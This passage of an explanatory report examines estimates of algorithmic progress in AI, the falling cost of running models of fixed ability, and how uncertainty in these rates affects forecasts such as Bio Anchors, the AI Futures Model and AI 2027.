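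But not all of the benefit comes from a stronger model. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues started with only 5 billion tokens of natural text and trained the rewriter on the same text. The rewriter was the same size as the new model and took less compute to train. Yet adding rewrites beat the best result from natural text alone at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. Including the rewriter's training would less than double the total training compute. Spending that extra compute on more passes through the natural text wouldn't have helped, because the 3-billion-parameter model got worse after three passes.

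Borrowed compute also can't explain all the fast estimates. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distillation and synthetic data and still found very high rates of progress. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader reports a more than tenfold saving on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, among model families that used neither.

### Methods that need compute

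Dividing the gains into shares assumes that compute and methods contribute separately, but many methods, such as the scale-dependent innovations in the previous section, help little without a lot of compute. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. It also quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Developers therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale.

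*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. For each of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett added up the compute used by the training runs in the paper that introduced it. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Among the others, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. This is much faster than the fall in the price of computation, so researchers were also spending more.

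About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that capping compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and adds that researchers short of compute would learn to use it more carefully.

The estimates are probably too low, though. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each innovation built on, and later tests that showed it still worked in larger models. They also exclude the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnett's evidence is consistent with small teams being able to invent methods that only large companies can afford to confirm at the largest scale.

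A Shapley calculation based on final training runs gives compute no credit for these experiments, and that omission could be large. Citing media reports, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for serving users or for final training runs.

### A better model with less compute

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, even though its final training run probably used less compute. Dividing the improvement between compute and methods would therefore give compute a negative share and methods more than 100 percent.

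Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) expresses the saving from reasoning training in dollars. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the new techniques could match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and no change in post-training spending. Epoch AI stresses that this tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate based on limited data.

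The extra compute in GPT-4.5 still appears to have improved the model. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and did at least as well as expected from the trend among Meta's Llama 3 models. But OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

OpenAI also had practical reasons to keep GPT-5 small. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. To continue the growth in training compute of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, which would have occupied around half of those chips for three months. OpenAI needed the chips for its users and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors to release a better model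 soon.

GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI infers this from OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Those figures cover all of the company's research, so they don't show how much went into either model. Still, describing GPT-5 as progress without more compute is misleading, because OpenAI may have used much of the increase to find the methods that reduced the compute needed for the final run.

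### Shares and spending decisions

The historical shares matter to planners mainly because the overall trend overstates the progress to expect from a project whose compute won't grow. By Ho and colleagues' figures, effective compute grew about 14-fold a year between 2014 and 2023, but better methods supplied only a threefold annual gain. A public computing centre that keeps the same machines for five years can expect at most the gain from methods, and less if some of those methods depend on larger training runs.

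A planner can't tell how fast methods are improving from their share of the gains. If methods improve threefold a year while compute grows fourfold, methods account for 44 percent of the logarithmic growth. If compute then stops growing, their share rises to 100 percent even though they are improving no faster than before.

It also doesn't show how much of the improvement would be lost without one of the inputs. In the SAT-solving example, the new computer gets 45 percent of the credit, but 70 percent of the improvement would be lost without it, and 80 percent would be lost without the new programs. These losses add up to more than 100 percent because much of the improvement needed both.

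A planner choosing between chips, data and engineers needs to know how much each would add to what the project already has, at the scale where the project will run. In Patel and Han's experiment, a team still using the 2019 dataset could gain 3.7-fold by adopting the 2025 recipe. A team already using the 2025 dataset would gain only about 25 percent from the same change.

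## The falling cost of running a model of fixed ability

A developer trains a model once, but users pay every time they run it. A hospital that buys answers from an AI service isn't billed for training, so it cares about efficiency in use, which is how cheaply a model of a given ability completes a task.

Models can become more efficient to run while becoming less efficient to train, because a smaller model takes less compute to run however long it was trained. Suppose a developer keeps the same methods but halves the size of a model and makes up for it by training on two and a half times as much text. Training takes 25 percent more compute, but generating each token takes half as many operations.

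### What moves the price

The price of completing a task is roughly the product of four factors:

price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Longer reasoning raises the number of tokens, while smaller models need fewer operations per token. In a 2024 post, the venture capital firm a16z said that a major reason small models had improved was that they were trained on far more text than the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. The French technology site Clubic, in *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, also credits distillation and quantisation, which reduces the memory a model needs by storing its parameters less precisely.

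Each operation costs less when chips improve and when better serving software keeps them busy, for example by processing many users' requests together. Competition also lowers the markup. According to a16z, open-weight models lowered it by letting rival companies host the same model. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks.

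According to prices collected by Epoch AI, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and scored 43.9 percent on MMLU. In September 2024, Llama 3.2 3B cost $0.08 and scored 64 percent, a 750-fold drop in price. The newer model has about 3 billion parameters, 58 times fewer than GPT-3, which leaves a factor of 13 to explain. If chips delivered 30 percent more performance per dollar each year, hardware accounts for a factor of about 2, leaving about 6 for serving software, quantisation and thinner margins. The prices don't show how much each of those three contributed, or how much of the reduction in size came from better methods rather than longer training or help from a larger model.

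### From a price fall to a rate of algorithmic progress

*The Price of Progress*, another study led by Hans Gundlach, tries to isolate the part due to algorithms. The team collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using archived web pages and always taking the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (very hard multiple-choice science questions), a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software problems). For each benchmark they then fitted

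log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score) and t is time in years. With the score held fixed, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

The main analysis includes only "Pareto" models, which no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Their prices fell by a factor of about 5 to 12 a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, the team first restricted the analysis to open-weight models, then removed the effect of falling hardware costs. The table shows yearly factors with 90 percent intervals.

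| Benchmark and models | Fall in price | After removing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Pareto | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.7 (1.7 to 8.1) |
| GPQA Diamond, Pareto, open-weight | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| GPQA Diamond, all open-weight | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) | 0.85 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| AIME, Pareto | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 8.2 (3.7 to 18.1) |
| AIME, Pareto, open-weight | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
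| AIME, all open-weight | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2) | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.6) |

The estimate of about 3 times a year for algorithms comes from the Pareto open-weight rows. SWE-bench Verified had too few open-weight models for this calculation. The interval for its overall price fall (0.7 to 32) includes 1, which would mean no change in price.

Restricting the data to open-weight models is supposed to remove the effect of shrinking profit margins. Anyone with suitable chips can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The approach assumes that hosts' markups didn't change much over those 19 months, and that open-weight models, though behind the best closed ones, improved just as fast.

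The results give some reason to doubt that this step isolates the effect of competition. When the sample included closed models, prices fell 2.5 times as fast on AIME but only 1.15 times as fast on GPQA Diamond. A seller charges the same per token for mathematics and science, so a change in markup should affect both benchmarks about equally. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, or the difference may be noise, given how wide the intervals are.

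In the hardware step, the team assumed that hosts' costs fell in line with the general trend in chips. It multiplied each price factor by 0.7, taking the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance to fall 30 percent a year. But the source it cites is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean that the cost falls only 23 percent a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead raises the two open-weight estimates from 3.2 and 3.3 to 3.5 and 3.6. The intervals in the last column also leave out any uncertainty in the hardware trend.

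The choice of models matters much more. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. That is less than the allowance for hardware, which taken literally means that algorithms got worse. The team argues that many developers design models for other goals, such as speed, and that a cost-conscious buyer would ignore the poor-value ones. Excluding those models is reasonable for describing what a buyer can get, but the Pareto filter also biases the estimate towards a fall in price, because it removes later models that were worse value than earlier ones and keeps the earlier ones.

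Whatever remains after both steps counts as algorithmic progress, including gains from better data, distillation and serving software. Most estimates of training efficiency are also residuals.

### Token prices and task prices

Many published figures give the price per token, which leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's score on one of six benchmarks. Across 21 combinations of benchmark and score, that price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, and the fitted prices imply a median factor of about 50.

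The rate of roughly 900-fold per year is based on only four models. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and by December Phi 4 matched its GPQA Diamond score for $0.12. Epoch AI fitted a line through the four prices, and the rate comes from extending that seven-month trend to a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest price falls are recent and may not last.

A buyer who looks only at token prices can badly overestimate the saving. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 5,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 5 cents. Its successor costs $1 per million tokens but uses 40,000 tokens because it reasons at greater length, so the task costs 4 cents. The token price fell tenfold, but the tokens per task rose eightfold, so the buyer saves only 20 percent. If the successor had used 60,000 tokens, the task would have cost 6 cents, more than before.

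In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, counting every token, had fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. The estimate, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, uses five benchmarks and the cheapest model that reaches each performance level. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of their report, OpenAI's o3 could answer 81 percent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall.

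The cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. On average, it fell 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reached the level, or by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it fell 32 percent a quarter, or by a factor of about 5 a year. *The Price of Progress* found a similar pattern, with prices falling by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

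Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level of ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, the cost of producing the answers may not be falling as fast as their price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models specifically for the benchmarks, and that few users keep switching to the cheapest model.

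Running the best available model has become more expensive, even as the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Both trends can hold because each new record came from a model that was larger or reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, holding the price constant roughly halves the yearly improvement of the Pareto models, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. On AIME, the improvement falls only from 2.6 to 2.2.

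A higher cost per task can also mean that the tasks have become bigger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this explains most of the rise in the cost of using leading models. It estimates that on tasks of the length that a model completes successfully half the time, the model costs about 3 percent as much as a human, and that this percentage hasn't grown as models have improved.

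### Prices across the whole market

Studies that follow the cheapest model at a given level of ability show what a buyer could pay by always switching to it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates how prices changed across the market, using 21,024 list prices and an ability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. It adjusts prices for ability, much as house prices can be adjusted for size. A regression relates the logarithm of a model's token price to its ability and the month, and the month terms show how the price of constant ability changed.

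From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40 percent a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Prices of models already on sale fell only about 7 percent a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. This suggests that sellers were not steadily cutting their margins on existing models, though they may have accepted lower margins on new ones.

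Zhu's estimate also depends on how far apart the scale places different models. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of models (the two versions have a correlation of 0.998). But when Zhu treats the ability scores as exact, the estimated yearly fall in cost shrinks from 59 to 32 percent.

Zhu calculated three series for the price per completed task. All end in July 2026, but they start at different dates because they pool different numbers of months. The series that starts in April 2025 rises 36 percent a year, the one from September 2025 more than doubles, and the one from March 2026 falls 38 percent. Every interval includes zero, so these data don't establish whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had only one measurement of tokens per task for each model, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The November 2026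 revision of the paper withdraws the per-task result that Zhu published in August. The paper also doesn't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, because it includes only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of ability.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) groups models by market tier and finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The table lists these rates alongside the others.

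| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times |
| Epoch AI, tasks | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a benchmark, Pareto models | 5 to 12 times |
| Zhu, whole market | Token price at constant ability | 1.7 times |
| Zhu, cheapest models | Lowest token price above a fixed ability | 1.6 or 2.3 times |
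| Du | Token price within a market tier | 1.6 or 1.9 times |

Averaging over the whole market explains only part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and the faster ones, because the cheapest models in Zhu's data also became cheaper fairly slowly. Zhu notes that the other studies cover different periods and levels of performance.

### What prices can reveal about algorithms

Prices are very useful evidence because companies publish them, while often keeping their training compute secret. But a large price drop in a single year is weak evidence of better algorithms. Suppose chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective, a seller halves its price by cutting its gross margin from 60 to 20 percent, and it switches to a model half the size, trained for longer. The price would fall by a factor of 5.2 without any improvement in algorithms.

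A seller can't keep halving its markup, so a price fall that continues for years is better evidence of efficiency gains. Hardware explains about a factor of 2 in the 750-fold fall from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2 3B. Even if lower margins explained another factor of 10, which would be a lot, a factor of more than 35 would remain for smaller models and better software. Running a model of that ability clearly became much more efficient, but we can't tell from prices how much of the gain came from new methods and how much from spending more on training.

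The threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* also doesn't confirm Ho and colleagues' estimate of a threefold yearly fall in training compute, because the two studies measure different quantities. Forecasters can't multiply the two rates to get a ninefold gain either, because that would count some discoveries twice. For example, a developer that finds a way to reach the same score with half the parameters and the same training text halves both the training compute and the cost of each token.

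## How uncertain the rate is, and what that does to forecasts

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ partly because the studies measure different things and partly because each measurement is imprecise. The table lists the main estimates as yearly factors.

| Source | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7 | none |
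| Erdil and Besiroglu | from 2012 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 | halving in 4 to 25 months (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 | 1 to 50 across model families |
| The same, ordinary regression | to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| The same, direct observation | to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 10 | 2 to 400 across score bands |
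| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Average of benchmarks | 16 | 2 to 200 (80%, for a forecast of 20) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 (sensitivity test) |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 2019–2026 | Loss of a 124-million-parameter model | 1.6 | none |
| Patel and Han, recipe and data | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 | none |
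| *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | Benchmark score, for the cost of running a model | about 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%) |

Epoch AI lists two more estimates, both 3× per year. One, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), mostly covers pre-training and has a 95 percent interval of 2× to 40×. The other is for post-training and comes from Anthropic, which calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it.

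### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is ordinary sampling error. Ho and colleagues estimated the return to compute from only twelve Llama models, and a few unusual models can tilt a trend line. More data would reduce this error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many models.

The estimate also depends on the statistical method. From the same scores, the main method gives a rate of 6× a year and an ordinary regression gives 20×. Data from more AI models of the usual kind would do little to settle which is right, because compute and release date would still rise together. A few models that broke this pattern, such as ones trained with old methods and a lot of compute, would be more informative.

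Hidden differences between developers are harder to deal with, because the selection bias that Whitfill described doesn't shrink as the data grow. With a hundred times more data, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but the estimate would be just as biased.

Developers could solve the problem of undisclosed compute by publishing their figures. Random errors in compute estimates mostly add noise, but methods that select the model with the lowest estimated compute at each score also tend to pick models whose compute was underestimated. The lack of disclosure is a bigger problem for post-training, where Epoch AI finds too little public data on compute to estimate a trend.

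The remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. The rate of progress in matching old benchmark scores can differ several-fold from the rate of progress in lowering the loss at a fixed amount of compute, even when both are correct. More data won't make the two rates agree, and their average doesn't measure either kind of progress.

Ho doubts it's a coincidence that different approaches all suggest compute requirements fall several-fold a year. But the benchmark studies by MIRI and by Ho and colleagues both depend on Epoch AI's figures for training compute and cover many of the same models, so they could share errors. Suppose each study is typically off by a factor of 2 because of an error common to all of them, and by another factor of 2 because of independent errors. A single study is then typically off by a factor of 2.7. Averaging five studies reduces that only to 2.1,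 compared with about 1.6 if none of the error were shared.

The experiments provide a more independent check because researchers chose the training runs themselves. They give rates of 1.6 to 2.1 times a year, lower than the central estimates from published language models. But they use small models and leave out post-training, so they don't rule out the faster rates. Still, no study that avoids selection bias has found a rate close to 10 times a year.

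### Carrying the error forward

Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is that the compute required for a given capability falls 10-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho says in Epoch AI's newsletter that this guess might change from day to day. The table applies the estimate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute today.

| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | After three years |
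|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ |

The slow and fast cases differ by a factor of 25 after one year and by almost 16,000 after three. If an H100 chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the computation needed after three years would take 1,000 chips about a year in the slow case and three days in the middle case. In the fast case, it would take a single chip a little over three weeks.

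Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to the rate of progress. The compute needed would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP after 6.6 years in the slow case, 2 years in the middle case and 1.2 years in the fast case. These dates differ by several years, whereas forecasts of the compute needed in three years differ by four orders of magnitude.

The table assumes that the rate stays the same for all three years. If each year's rate were drawn separately from Ho's range, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the 80 percent range after three years would be roughly 6 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That range is much narrower than the table's, but probably too narrow, because most of the uncertainty is about the current rate, and an error in estimating it would affect all three years.

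The forecast also depends on whether the gains from better methods vary with scale. At 10 times a year, three years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²³, if the gains were the same at every scale. But suppose the gain is 1,000-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP and shrinks by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold cut in compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Then the compute needed would fall only about 150-fold, to 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Ho and colleagues assume that the rate is the same at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵, because they don't have enough data to test whether it is.

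Ho checks the guess of 10 times a year by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models whose algorithms don't look very different. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such a gain, and thinks better data and scale dependence account for much of it. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up recently, in which case the rate was lower in earlier years and the total gain was less than a millionfold.

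Forecasters also can't simply apply a fast catch-up rate to the most capable models. A developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less compute. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation wouldn't let the developer train a more capable model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used a rate of algorithmic progress in a well-known forecast of when AI would match human abilities. Cotra made several guesses at how much training compute such an AI would need, for example by comparison with the computing capacity of the human brain, and averaged them. Cotra then projected how fast higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would increase effective compute, and calculated when it would reach the required amount. The central date was in the early 2050s.

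The Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of Cotra's model has held up well, but that its rate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Cotra expected progress of about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3-fold. Combined with smaller errors in the other inputs, this led Cotra to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold.

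In a simplified calculation, effective compute that grows 3.6-fold a year takes 21.6 years to increase by twelve orders of magnitude. Changing only the algorithmic rate from 1.3 to 3 times a year shortens this to about 13 years, and correcting the other inputs as well shortens it to 11.7. The anchors, which attracted much of the criticism, made less difference than the growth rate, because a tenfold error in the required compute would move Cotra's date by less than two years.

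Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year, but chose a slower rate for the forecast. Researchers can directly optimise for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained the kind of model the forecast was about. Cotra also said that this estimate was the part of the forecast that had received the least thought.

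On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for only about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3. The rest comes from the 16-month figure itself. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the choice of an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy, but that explanation is doubtful because Erdil and Besiroglu later used a different method and estimated a halving time of less than eight months near the same accuracy.

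The corrected rate is also an estimate. It equals the central estimate of the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and if Whitfill's tentative correction were right, the true rate would be even lower than Cotra's. Capable models arrived sooner than Cotra's forecast implied, which is better evidence than the corrected rate that the forecast was too slow.

The forecast's more basic mistake was to use a single value for something so uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized several of the model's main inputs for the same reason. In the simplified calculation, using the later figure of 3.6 times a year for physical compute and Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year for software gives anything from 5 to 14 years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

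### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a more recent model that also uses effective compute. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

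The August version, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), has three ways of estimating the effective compute an Automated Coder would need. They extrapolate time horizons, the revenue of AI companies, or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters give most weight to uplift. In a simple version of that method, uplift minus one grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

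months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Reaching the milestone would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to late 2027. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be in 2030.

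All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weak evidence, like the agreement between studies of algorithmic progress, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but accepts that they may still have been subconsciously biased.

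The rate of software progress has a different role in the AI Futures Project's model than in Cotra's. The AI Futures Project ties effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that the level of effective compute in August corresponded to a score of 161 and its growth to 15 points a year. An error in the rate of software progress would therefore change how much of the current capability trend the model attributes to compute, but not the trend itself. This would affect what the model predicts if compute growth slows down or research speeds up.

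A single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), changed the forecast in November. Its evaluators examined Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

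Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather rely only on them than on the best human team without AI.

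To update the model, Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date in the rest is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the filtered model gave later dates, because a higher starting point implies slower growth since then. They haven't worked out why the August model was wrong, so filtering it may keep whatever caused the error.

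The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and adding 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives roughly 1.7. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6 for that range. Outsiders can't narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

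Others responded more cautiously. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50 percent and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates a lot. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change.

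### Extrapolating capability directly

A forecaster can also extend the trend in capability without knowing what caused it, so this method doesn't need a rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year on their benchmark scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units, about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

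The narrow interval widens when Ho and colleagues convert their forecast into the length of tasks a model can complete. They project a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also tested how the method would have done in September 2024. It would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

Splitting the trend into compute and software can easily make such a forecast worse. In the relation that Ho and colleagues use, the yearly gain in capability is

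k × (ln g + ln c)

where k is the return to compute, g is the yearly factor for software and c is the yearly growth in training compute. The next table assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and combines their estimates of k and g from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

| Return to compute, k | Software factor, g | From software | From compute | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 4 (Llama 2) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
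| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 20 (Llama 3.1) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 20 (Llama 3.1) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 4 (Llama 2) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The software estimates in the first two rows differ fivefold, but both rows add up to nearly the observed 0.55 because each pair of values was derived to explain the same trend. The last two rows combine k from one family with g from the other, so the errors no longer cancel. A forecaster who takes a rate of algorithmic progress from one paper and a return to compute from another can make the same mistake without noticing.

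The split becomes useful when one of the inputs is about to leave its trend. If training compute stopped growing, direct extrapolation would still predict 0.55 units a year, while the first two rows predict 0.28 and 0.36. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 0.1 to 0.5 for this case. A forecaster who knows that compute will stop growing should prefer this wide range to the precise 0.55, which assumes that compute keeps growing.

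### How capability forecasts have done

Scores on a single new benchmark are especially hard to forecast. When nearly every model does badly, the results lie on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a gain of 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index is enough to raise a score from 20 to 80 percent. At the 15 points a year that the AI Futures Project uses, that gain takes about ten months, so models can go from failing most of a benchmark to solving most of it without any acceleration in progress.

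*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction from Cotra by predicting progress that was too fast. In the scenario, companies automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the predicted quantities were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

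They use the pace to correct the scenario's dates. In the scenario, an Automated Coder arrives about 1.75 years after publication. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, it would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027. At 65 percent it would arrive at the end of 2027, and at 90 percent in early 2027.

This is a fairly good record for an AI forecast, but the forecasters graded themselves, and the grade depends on how they average. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65 percent to between 75 and 84 percent, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. For the August grade, they dropped some older predictions. They also say that AI's boost to software research was much further behind the forecast than the other quantities were, which matters because the scenario depends on that boost.

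Naam argues that such forecasts do much worse when tested against the work AI companies actually give their models. Models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's data and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might need as little as a tenth of that.

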